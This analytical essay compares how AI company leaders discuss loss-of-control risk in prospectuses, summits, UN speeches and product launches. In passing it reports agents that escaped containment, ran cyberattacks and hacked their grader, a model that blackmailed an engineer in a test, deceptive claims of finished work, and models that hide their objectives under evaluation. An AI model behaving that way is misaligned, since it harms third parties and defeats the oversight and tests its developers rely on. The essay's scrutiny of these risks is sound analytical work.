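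This seemingly strong evidence that Amodei says one thing to diplomats and another to fund managers has two weaknesses. The sources are anonymous, and they described what the company emphasised in some meetings, not everything it said. The three people could have given the same account even if Anthropic had spent ten minutes on cures and five on rogue agents. The pitch also seems to have been optimistic about other subjects. When investors asked about cheap Chinese models, the company played down the competition. It may have been playing down anything that could worry a buyer, not loss of control in particular.

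The investors also hardly needed Amodei to brief them on the danger, because his warnings had been in the news all month. Several told Hirsch and colleagues that Anthropic could keep growing even if it slowed some of its development, since most of its revenue comes from businesses that have only begun to use the technology. This resembles the case in the two-audience model where investors dislike warnings, but not enough to stop a leader from giving them in public. But these investors were discussing a slowdown, not a catastrophe, and people who hope to buy shares have a reason to sound relaxed.

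Craig Coben, who used to run share offerings at Bank of America, compared the danger to "political risk", which he said investors learn to live with. The comparison is useful up to a point. Investors will buy shares in a mining company whose mine could be seized by the government, but at a lower price. They can look up how often governments have seized mines, and the company can often insure against it. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that escape control, and insurers don't generally cover litigation over a rogue agent, according to Hirsch and colleagues. Investors may be accepting this risk without having worked out how much less they should pay for the shares.

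OpenAI can't yet supply a comparison. Altman said in September that it was putting off its own listing until 2027.

### "Very paranoid"

On 13 November, six days before the listing, Amodei spoke to investors in a public conversation with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. He told Dimon "We're very paranoid" about AI safety, according to an AFP report in The Standard. JPMorgan was one of the lead banks selling the shares, so Dimon had a much larger stake in how the conversation went than a podcast host would.

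Investors could learn something about Anthropic from Amodei's remark but almost nothing about AI, because he didn't say what could go wrong, how badly or how soon. A buyer could conclude that the danger is terrible or that the company worries too much, and would think Anthropic careful either way.

Amodei then presented this care as profitable. He said Anthropic had chosen to concentrate on business customers because this was "synergistic with our focus on safety". The company had also moved towards coding tools and away from consumer chatbots. His reasoning was presumably that a bank giving an AI agent access to its accounts needs the agent to follow instructions and do nothing else, so research that makes models obedient also makes them easier to sell.

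Commercial pressure does most to prevent failures that customers can see, which is the kind of safety that matters least to the worst outcomes. If a bank's AI agent deletes a file it should have kept, the bank will complain and Anthropic has a reason to fix the model. But a model that behaves well for the bank while concealing its objectives would earn just as much money, at least for a while, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models are getting better at concealment.

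Selling to businesses also creates some of the danger, although Amodei presented business software as the safer path. The agents that Anthropic's lawyers warned about in writing, which could act before anyone can step in, are tools for businesses. A chatbot that helps a teenager with homework can do harm in other ways, but it doesn't usually hold the passwords to a company's servers.

Safety sometimes costs Anthropic sales as well. NDTV Profit notes that the company says it limited the release of its Mythos model because the model was so good at hacking, and may have lost near-term revenue as a result. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can also turn down deals on safety grounds even when accepting them would make shareholders more money. Giving up revenue for safety is better evidence of sincerity than using the word "paranoid".

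Amodei's message about speed changed in the same way. In his September essay, he had urged the industry to slow down because AI was progressing rapidly. In November he presented that progress to Dimon's audience as a reason to buy shares. "You're on an exponential of cognition," he told them, and said that new markets would open as the exponential continued. He expected scientific research to become a much larger business than coding. The two views are compatible, but investors need to know about the call to slow down to judge these prospects, since a company that slows down for safety will reach those markets later.

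The Standard published a short news report, not a transcript, so Amodei may have explained the danger to Dimon at more length. The reporter focused mainly on safety and hiring, which suggests that any discussion of AI escaping control wasn't the most striking part of the event.

### The day the shares began to trade

Amodei was more direct on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares started trading on the Nasdaq. In remarks reported by Business Today, he listed misuse by individuals or states, economic disruption, and loss of control over the systems as severe hazards from AI. He said avoiding them would depend on developers' choices.

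He named loss of control without explaining how it could happen or how likely it was. He then said that "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us" and that Anthropic's talented staff would have to spend more of their effort on "double- and triple-checking" that its systems are safe. At the JPMorgan event six days earlier, safety had been presented as an achievement that shaped the company's culture and strategy, but now he described it as mostly unfinished work that would take the time of the same people who build the products.

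"Difficult work ahead" was still a gentle way to put it, since Evan Hubinger had written in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The phrase could also describe work that engineers know how to do but haven't finished. Checking a system three times helps only if the checks can detect the fault.

Amodei soon became more hopeful. He recalled that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and said AI working with people "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade". He ended by inviting his listeners to join Anthropic's mission. Biology and cures had come up in the private meetings and were prominent in public too. They are unlikely to be only a sales theme, since Amodei trained as a biologist and lost his father to a disease that can now be cured.

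Nobody had asked Amodei about loss of control that day, so he deserves credit for raising it in front of investors. On the downplaying account, he should have stayed quiet at this kind of event. Its defenders can answer that he spoke when candour carried less financial risk. Anthropic had fixed the price of its shares the day before, so a frightening remark on Thursday couldn't lower what buyers had agreed to pay on Wednesday. It could still have hurt the market price, and with it the wealth of Amodei and his staff. Anyone who had followed him for a few years would also have found it odd if he had left the subject out.

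### What the demand for shares can't show

By the fourth day of Anthropic's roadshow, investors had ordered roughly six times the number of shares on offer, according to NDTV Profit. The company then raised the size of the sale and the price, and sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17 per cent.

It is tempting to conclude that the warnings did no harm, or even that they helped. The orders don't support either conclusion. Suppose three investors are deciding whether to buy at $83:

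- One ignores the warnings and thinks a share is worth $100.
- One takes them seriously. She sees a 10 per cent chance that a rogue agent will bring lawsuits costing $40 a share, so she takes off $4 and values the share at $96.
- One thinks that such a dangerous technology must be very powerful, and adds $10, which makes $110.

Suppose three investors read a company's warnings about losing control of AI, and all three buy shares. If the warnings lowered one investor's valuation of the company, raised another's and left the third's unchanged, the order book would look the same as if nobody had read them. Measuring the warnings' effect would require offering the same investors shares in the same company with and without the warnings.

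The size of the order book is also a loose measure of enthusiasm. Investors in a popular sale often ask for more shares than they want, because they expect the banks to give them only a fraction of their order. Someone who wants a million shares and expects to get a sixth of the order may ask for six million.

The share price also doesn't show how much the warnings alone affected investors. Earlier in the year, people had talked of a value of $2 trillion for Anthropic. The top of the first price range implied about $1.4 trillion, and the first day's trading ended at about $1.8 trillion. That rise came within days, though the same dangers had been in print since October, which makes it harder to read the earlier fall as a discount for danger. Other things plainly moved the price a great deal. Shares in AI companies were swinging sharply that month, and Anthropic's revenue was growing extraordinarily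 fast.

SpaceX offers a rough comparison. Its prospectus discussed the dangers of AI much less than Anthropic's did, and its finance chief told analysts in August that its share sale had raised about $85.7 billion, a similar amount to Anthropic's. Investors will evidently buy shares on this scale without a warning about humanity's future. But SpaceX's rockets, satellites and association with Musk also attract investors, so its sale can't show how much Anthropic would have raised if Amodei had spent the past three years saying that everything was under control.

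## What leaders say at summits and product launches

At both summits and product launches, chief executives give prepared speeches in public, usually with nobody to question them, and neither setting carries the legal risks of a prospectus. If an executive talks about losing control of AI at one but not the other, the most likely reasons are who is listening and what he wants from them.

Leaders talk about losing control of AI more at summits, but summits differ a great deal. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk made one of the bluntest remarks about whether AI will be good for humanity.

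### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and one of its round tables was on loss of control. Musk told reporters at the summit that people would soon face something far cleverer than themselves. He wasn't sure they could control it, but he thought they could try to guide it.

In his prepared remarks at Bletchley, Amodei explained Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. At the policy's third level, a model could meaningfully help someone build weapons capable of mass killing. At the fourth, the danger from misuse grows, and autonomous systems might also escape human control. He had presented the dangers in the same order to the Senate that July. The Bletchley remarks were more useful in one respect, because they linked the danger to abilities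 that someone could test for and committed the company to act when a model acquired them.

The focus had moved away from safety by February 2025, when France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told attendees that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity in a written statement, in which Anthropic also warned of "the autonomous risks of powerful AI systems" and pointed to a report by nearly 100 experts that covered "loss of control" scenarios. Anthropic added that its own research had found that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals, even after training that seems innocuous.

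Amodei raised the subject of losing control of AI despite the Paris summit's theme. But he did so in writing, where a delegate could easily miss it, and he took the phrase "loss of control" from other people's report.

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was about AI's "impact". Altman said there that the world urgently needed rules and safeguards for AI, and perhaps a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could respond quickly to changes, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He also forecast early forms of superintelligence in the near future. He stressed the danger of centralisation and presented society's resilience as a core safety strategy. The tone towards the end was hopeful, according to Digital Watch's session report.

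Altman's comparison with the IAEA sounds grave, but it doesn't fit loss of control very well. The agency's inspectors check that governments aren't secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons, which is misuse. A body meant to prevent loss of control would also have to examine AI systems that, unlike uranium, might behave differently during an inspection, and it would have to look inside the laboratories before a model was released.

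Four months later, in June, Altman told the leaders of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," and asked governments to set global standards for deploying AI. *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (The Star, 2026) quotes the line from excerpts that OpenAI itself released, so the company wanted people to repeat it. Altman made much the same appeal at the UN in September, after the July break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in can't have prompted his call for governments to take charge, since he had already made it in June, but it may well have changed how he explained the need for it.

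The host's theme seems to have affected Altman more than Amodei. Amodei brought up loss of control at a summit about safety and again around the Paris summit, whose organizers wanted to move away from the subject. These are only two occasions, and Amodei also had less to lose by raising an unwelcome subject in Paris, because his company is known for talking about safety.

### Altman at the Security Council

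The UN Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Security Council Report, a group that follows the Council's work, as cited in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Council had first met on AI in 2023, when China worried about AI bolting like a "runaway horse" and American diplomats worried about censorship, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. France convened the 2026 meeting two months after the break-ins, and a chief executive who ignored loss of control there would have looked foolish.

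Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first and named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control. Altman spoke next. He largely agreed with Bengio but saw two main dangers, loss of control and concentrated power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. It was unusual for an AI executive to leave out misuse, which most of them find the easiest danger to discuss.

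Altman's explanation of how people might lose control of AI focused on speed. According to *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, a long summary of the speech by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI. He said progress could accelerate sharply if companies automate more of that work, and that this calls for great caution. Mediafax reports that he also wanted alignment and safety techniques to advance at least as fast as the models' abilities. Anthropic made a similar point about its own research in its prospectus a month later. Altman described it as a problem for the world, and IT之家's summary does not mention how much of OpenAI's research the company's models already do.

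Altman mentioned only other people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. He said that 10 per cent, 1 per cent, 12 per cent and 0.1 per cent would all be unacceptable. There is a good argument for worrying about even a 0.1 per cent risk. If laboratories train 50 very powerful models, and each one independently carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5 per cent.

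Taken literally, though, the statement would require OpenAI to stop training new and more capable models, because nobody can show that their risk is zero. Altman's more practical rule was that companies should not train models unless they can make a very strong case that people will be able to control them. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) gives a similar version, in which developers should avoid building systems that they can't monitor or whose alignment and safety they can't adequately assure. The effect of this rule depends on how strong the case has to be and who judges it, and it may change little if OpenAI judges its own case.

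According to Mint, Altman said OpenAI would follow a "middle path" between blind optimism and "doomerism". His refusal to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is less moderate than that suggests, and is close to what many people labelled doomers have been asking for. Rejecting the label let him take this position without joining the group, which may have made the ministers in the room more willing to listen to him. It also let him avoid saying how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

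The speech also contained a good deal of promotion. Altman told the Council that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion. Stanciuc notes that nobody had independently verified the result. According to IT之家's summary, Altman presented mathematics as a route to better medicine and higher living standards. He could instead have used the result to show how fast AI was moving and so why people might lose track of it.

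Altman ended by describing a crossroads. On one path, in the passage quoted by ABC News, a few hold the power, outsiders can't see how they decide, and the public feels the technology is being imposed on it. On the other path, AI "works for people". Both paths are about which people AI serves, so the ending mostly left out the first danger he had raised, that AI itself might leave people unable to intervene. A delegate who remembered only the ending would have come away with a warning about powerful companies and governments.

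### What Amodei asked for

Amodei told the Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, and called it the most important global security issue. According to Yeni Şafak, he warned that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons and that models' abilities might grow faster than developers' ability to control them. He put misuse first, a danger Altman had dropped from Bengio's list.

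The order may partly reflect what the Council could agree on. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. Governments already have a treaty against such weapons and don't want terrorists to have them, but they have no comparable agreement about AI that acts on its own. The ban, the more modest and familiar half of his message, also made the better headline, as in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

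His other proposals bear more directly on loss of control. He wanted countries to have ways to assess what the most advanced models can do and to verify one another's commitments. He also wanted them to notify each other of AI incidents that seriously threaten global security, and to set global standards for testing models for misuse and loss-of-control risks.

A common testing standard would make it easier to compare the safety of different companies' models. Today each company can choose its own tests and describe the results in its own words. Suppose one company checks whether its model will copy itself to another computer when it has the chance, another checks whether its model will obey an order to stop, and both announce that their model passed. A government can't tell from this which model is safer, and each model might fail the test the other passed. Under a common standard, both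 companies would have to run both tests under the same conditions.

A worldwide standard wouldn't solve the harder problem of models that behave well only while someone is testing them, and a standard that missed this problem might give 193 countries false comfort. Amodei's request is still more specific than asking governments to "cooperate", because experts could start writing a standard.

He followed his warning about humanity by telling a room full of diplomats that Anthropic has "the best track record in the industry for preventing these risks", as ABC News quotes him. His company later made the same pitch to shareholders. Altman had just given the opposite advice. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* quotes him warning that a company or country that believes only it can be trusted with AI "can use that belief to justify almost anything else".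 Altman named nobody, but anyone who follows the rivalry between the two companies would probably have thought of Anthropic.

### Bengio on the race

Bengio addressed the same audience on the same theme as the two executives, but he had no company to protect. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he accused the companies of offering "no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit their products pose. He also rejected their frequent argument that none of them can safely slow down alone because a less careful rival would take the lead. He called the race "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves", and said that the companies have "told us they would slow down if they could" and that they can.

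He said this before Altman and Amodei spoke, so he was responding to what the companies had been saying for years. Both men then more or less conceded the point. Altman denied that OpenAI was locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and said, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past." Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary".

This concession matters because an executive who believes he is trapped, and that stopping would only hand the work to someone worse, can warn about catastrophe and keep building without contradicting himself. If he isn't trapped, every model he trains is his own decision, and he needs to explain why the risk is worth taking. That is harder for Altman to explain because he has said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable.

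Bengio may have oversimplified, though. A laboratory that delays a model by three months to test it better reduces the risk from that model, but the total risk may not fall if its rivals speed up in the meantime. Bengio seems to accept this, because he told the Council not to count on the companies' restraint. He asked for licences, for compulsory liability insurance, and for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy.

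| | Bengio | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Misuse, concentrated power, loss of control | Loss of control, concentrated power | Biological weapons, models that outrun their developers' control |
| The race | The companies chose it | OpenAI can slow down and has done so | Anthropic will slow down as much as necessary |
| What should happen before training | Independent experts are satisfied | The company has a very strong case that people can control the model | No rule reported |
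| Main request | Licences, insurance, incident reports | National and international standards, incident reports | A ban on AI bioweapons, common tests, notice of incidents |

The speakers differed most in how they discussed the events of the summer. Bengio told ambassadors that AI agents had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He said these acts "would be crimes if committed by a human". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, described being a target of the attacks. In IT之家's summary, Altman calls for quick and accurate reporting of incidents so that the world can learn from failures before they become disasters, but he doesn't discuss OpenAI's own incidents.

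But Altman said more than Bengio about how loss of control might happen in the future. Bengio listed it third, gave no probability, and didn't explain how it would happen on a scale that threatened humanity. It seems that an executive, unlike a scientist without a company, finds it easier to describe what AI in general might do one day than what his own agents did in July.

Delangue also had an interest, since his company's business is sharing open models. According to Mint, he told the Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because the American ones had more restrictions, and that the world needed open-source AI "more than ever". All the company representatives at the meeting saw the summer's events as support for their own businesses.

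### Whether the speeches cost anything

Officials at the foreign ministers' meeting disagreed about the warning. Britain's foreign minister, Ed Miliband, accepted it. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said, according to ABC News. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with new global bodies. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

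Altman and Amodei were therefore contradicting the government that matters most to their companies. Trump had personally unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture backed by OpenAI, according to The New Republic. If the two men had only wanted to please the powerful, they would have chosen softer words or stayed at home, so this is some evidence that they were not just matching their audience's mood.

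The two executives' call for global rules isn't strong evidence, because the United States can veto any binding resolution in the Security Council. They could ask for such rules knowing that the Council was very unlikely to impose any. According to IT之家, Altman also said that each government could decide how to fit the standards into its own law, and that the standards should not favour established companies or one business model. The first point left his own government some room. OpenAI had published its proposal for the standards the day before, so the speech was partly a presentation of existing company policy.

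Altman and Amodei also avoided naming the worst outcome. Zee News concludes that neither man endorsed "a doomsday scenario or an extinction-level event". That is a fair description of Altman's speech but a generous reading of Amodei's, since a risk to "humanity as a whole" is hard to interpret as anything much milder than extinction or permanent disaster. Worried listeners will take Amodei's phrase literally, but diplomats can repeat it to their governments without causing alarm.

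### Musk's launch of Grok 4

If the occasion kept executives quiet about danger, they should say the least about it at product launches, where the audience has come to see what the product can do and the speaker controls every minute.

Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream on the night of 9 July 2025 and claimed that it was smarter than almost all graduate students, in every subject at once. He then asked whether this would be bad or good for humanity. He thought it would most likely be good, but said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

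He said this without being asked. He also compared AI to a gifted child, a comparison he repeated to a jury the following spring. He said little about how control might be lost and put no number on the risk. Even so, the head of a car company would be unlikely to launch a new model by saying that it will probably be good for its passengers.

Musk talks this way almost everywhere, including at dinners, in court and on television, where he had different things to sell or nothing at all. Habit is therefore a simpler explanation for this remark than promotion, although a machine that might decide humanity's fate does sound more impressive than an ordinary writing tool. His silence on SpaceX's earnings call in August 2026 is more interesting as a result, because habit alone should have led him to raise the subject there too.

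xAI also published no safety document for Grok 4 on the day of the launch. Its model card, which describes the tests the company ran on the model, came out about six weeks later. The delay came at a bad time, because only a day before the launch xAI had been deleting antisemitic posts that Grok had written on X, Musk's social network. Customers who wanted to know how the company had tested the new version for such behaviour had very little information beyond Musk's reflections on humanity.

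### GPT-5 and its system card

OpenAI did nearly the reverse at the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman told viewers that talking to GPT-3 was like talking to a high-school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, while GPT-5 was like having an expert with a PhD in any subject on demand. The comparison promoted the model's usefulness and did not address whether such an expert might act against its employer.

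The system card, OpenAI's name for its safety document, came out on the same day and dealt with that question at some length. To guard against misuse, OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and so added safeguards against people who might use it to make weapons. The card also summarised tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR examined whether GPT-5 could sabotage research or copy itself and survive without human help, and concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in these ways.

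OpenAI used a finding from its safety work to promote GPT-5. In the launch announcement, it reported that 2.1 per cent of the reasoning version's responses on realistic ChatGPT traffic were deceptive, down from 4.8 per cent for an earlier model, o3. Deception here includes claiming to have finished a task that the model hadn't done. It makes sense to advertise this, because customers dislike being lied to and the rate had fallen by more than half. But the rate can also sound alarming, since it would mean 21,000 deceptive responses in every million.

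So OpenAI divided up the subject at the launch more than it suppressed it. The chief executive described the model's abilities, the announcement gave the safety results that customers would welcome, and the system card covered the tests for self-copying and sabotage. This is partly sensible, because METR's methods would bore a livestream audience and a written document has room for the conditions and caveats that test results need. But it also lets a chief executive launch a model without mentioning loss of control, while his company can truthfully say it discussed the subject that day.

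Few customers read these documents, but reporters and rival researchers do, so a company can't count on a striking result going unnoticed there. Anthropic described the test in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in the system card it published with the model in May 2025. It became one of the best-known stories about AI misbehaviour, and Amodei was still answering questions about it on television that November. Routine results get less attention. A statement that a model is unlikely to survive on its own doesn't make headlines, even though readers would learn more about how close the danger is from changes in that judgement between models than from a single striking result.

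### Promises about training, documents about release

The launches of September 2026 came shortly before the speeches at the UN. OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, one day before Amodei promised the Council that "every successive AI technology that we release is actually safe". Nobody could check that promise from the speech. Because it covers each new model, the natural place to check it is that model's safety document, where outsiders can at least see which tests the company ran and what it counted as passing.

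Altman's rule can't be checked in that way, because it applies to training. A document published on launch day comes months too late to show whether the company had a strong case for control before training began, and it may never appear at all. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had no launch-day system card, because OpenAI had not released it. If laboratories keep their most capable models in-house for longer, safety results published at launch will cover less and less of the danger that their leaders describe at summits.

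## Setting or date: the same leader within a few weeks

The committee changed between Altman's 2023 and 2025 testimony, but so did the political climate and OpenAI's commercial interests. Comparing the two hearings therefore can't show how much the senators he faced affected what he said.

Differences in date can even make settings appear to differ when they don't. Suppose an executive mentions loss of control in half of his appearances in 2023 and a tenth of them in 2025, whatever the audience. In 2023 he gives 20 interviews and 4 investor talks. In 2025, with a share sale coming, he gives 10 interviews and 30 investor talks. Overall, he mentions the danger in 11 of 30 interviews (37 per cent) but only 5 of 34 investor talks (15 per cent). He seems to avoid the subject with investors, but the gap arises because he gave most of his investor talks in 2025, when he mentioned it less often to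 every audience.

A matched comparison avoids this by using statements one leader made in different settings within a few weeks, when his beliefs, his company and the political climate have had little time to change. Amodei's statements allow one such comparison, from autumn 2026, and Altman's allow two, from spring 2023 and September 2026.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his own website on 12 September 2026. He began with the benefits of AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and then listed its risks, starting with loss of control. His main demand was that companies "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

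Two developments had convinced him. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" if left unchecked, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

The other development was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei described agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He thought an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the potential damage to grow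 as AI became more powerful. He acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic and urged every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted to slow down in 2023, when thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause. Models at the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, he said, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two of such research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

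His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately. According to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, the evaluators get desks, passes and company laptops, and they can publish their findings without letting the company edit them.
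- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. CzechCrunch gives the example of a checkpoint: once a model can escape from ordinary containment, it has to pass a certification before development goes further. Rivals who made such a deal might break competition law, so Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States, and he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

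He was explicit that "pacing" doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also rejected Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks obey supervisors for fear of government penalties. An evaluator who can publish could embarrass Anthropic, but could not fine it or stop a launch.

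Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the share sale was already under way when the essay appeared. That makes Amodei's motives harder to judge but the comparison cleaner, because he had a share sale to protect in both September and November.

### From the essay to the stock exchange

The table applies the five questions to what Amodei and his company said over the next ten weeks. It compares only statements, so it leaves out the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, which is evidence of what Anthropic did after the essay.

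| Occasion, 2026 | Mechanism? | How bad? | Probability or date? | Own models? | Who raised the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 12 September | Yes: AI speeds up AI research; a misaligned swarm seizes the internet | Hundreds of billions of dollars, then worse | 6 to 12 months | Yes: incidents at Anthropic | Amodei |
| UN speech, 23 September | Partly: abilities outgrow developers' control | "Humanity as a whole" | None reported | Only in a promise about releases | Amodei, at a meeting on AI's dangers |
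| Prospectus, 26 October | Yes: models resist shutdown or pass on hidden flaws | "Catastrophic or existential" | None reported | Yes: four models that broke into other organisations | Anthropic, as the law requires |
| Talk with Jamie Dimon, 13 November | None reported | None reported | None reported | Only "We're very paranoid" | Not reported |
| Listing day, 19 November | None reported | A severe hazard | None reported | Yes: the hardest safety work lies ahead | Amodei |

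In the eleven days between the essay and the UN speech, the harm Amodei described grew from a wrecked internet to a danger to all of humanity, but he gave less detail. Press accounts of the speech don't mention the botnet or its date. He also emphasized misuse more. Both developments that had prompted the essay concerned loss of control, but at the UN he put biological weapons first and made a ban on them his opening request.

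That change of emphasis appears even between statements he made within a few weeks of each other. The most plausible explanation is that he tailored his remarks to his audience, as an honest speaker also would, because diplomats can agree on a weapons ban more easily than they can stop a botnet.

The prospectus came six weeks after the essay and repeats one of its warnings in nearly the same form. In the essay, Amodei wrote that AI could progress faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Anthropic told investors that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to KSAT, and that this could adversely affect its business. The investors' version replaces "control" with "safeguard" and adds the harm to the company. That addition supports the view that rules explain the difference, because securities law requires companies to explain how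 a risk could affect them.

Eighteen days after that filing, Amodei talked to Dimon at JPMorgan's event. If he was vaguer there than in writing, it wasn't because he hoped the investors would miss the written version. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) reports that, according to one guest, the bank's gift bags contained the prospectus. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Plans IPO Live Stream With Amodei, JPMorgan CEO Dimon* reported that Anthropic also planned to stream the event live, which would let anyone compare his words with the essay.

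The danger he discussed at length was financial. He called computing power "the deepest business dilemma that the company faces", since Anthropic must order it a year or two ahead without knowing its future revenue. If it buys too little, it can't serve its customers, and if it buys too much, it may overextend itself. He told investors how Anthropic could run out of money and over what time frame, but reporters quoted no such details from him about losing control of AI.

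Both the legal view and the downplaying account predict the difference between the prospectus and the talk. The talk counts against the simplest form of the promotion account, in which warnings help sell shares, because Amodei gave his vaguest warning to people deciding whether to buy and his most detailed one to the general public. It doesn't count against the version in which warnings are meant to steer regulation, because the essay contained many requests for regulation.

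None of the accounts of these five occasions includes a probability of disaster from Amodei, although he had given one on stage a year earlier. He may have explained why at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of catastrophe. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and on that view a single number is misleading in any setting.

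The second essay also contrasts with his remarks on listing day, 19 November, less than two weeks earlier, when he named loss of control without explaining it. In the essay he wrote that it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The shares were already trading on both occasions, so the extra detail is probably due more to the essay's length than to any new freedom to speak.

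### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

NDTV's *"Will Slow Down As Much As Necessary", Says Anthropic CEO* quotes Amodei's promise at the UN that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to ensure that "every successive AI technology that we release is actually safe". A month later, Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded that pacing the frontier "is not something they will do on their own". On his reading, Anthropic would let the evaluators in but would do the rest only if the whole industry did.

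The UN promise is about releases, while the position Mowshowitz describes is about the overall speed of development, so the two are compatible even though they sound like opposite promises to two audiences. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in March, finds that it hides its objectives during tests, repairs and retests it, and releases it in July. The company would have kept its promise to the UN even if it spent those four months training a more capable successor at full speed, and so hadn't slowed development at all.

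Musk made much the same distinction after endorsing the essay. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Amodei had also been open with the diplomats about the limit. In the September essay, the evaluators were the only step Anthropic would take unilaterally, and The Indian Express reported that he told the Security Council "no company and no nation can manage this alone". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reproduces an earlier statement in which Anthropic argued against stopping alone, because a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation the company wanted.

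So the two texts don't contradict each other, but they could still leave their audiences with different expectations. A diplomat who hears "we will slow down" will probably think of the race as a whole, which the promise doesn't cover. The promise also doesn't cover the essay's main concern, AI that speeds up AI research, because that happens inside the laboratory before anyone releases anything.

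The tension between the essay and the prospectus is sharper. In September Amodei wrote that companies should pursue AI that improves AI very carefully, "if at all", yet Mowshowitz found it at the core of the business plan that Anthropic gave investors in October. The two are compatible if every company accepts the same limit, as Amodei was asking them to. If the others refuse, he has to choose between the caution he recommended publicly and the plan he described to investors.

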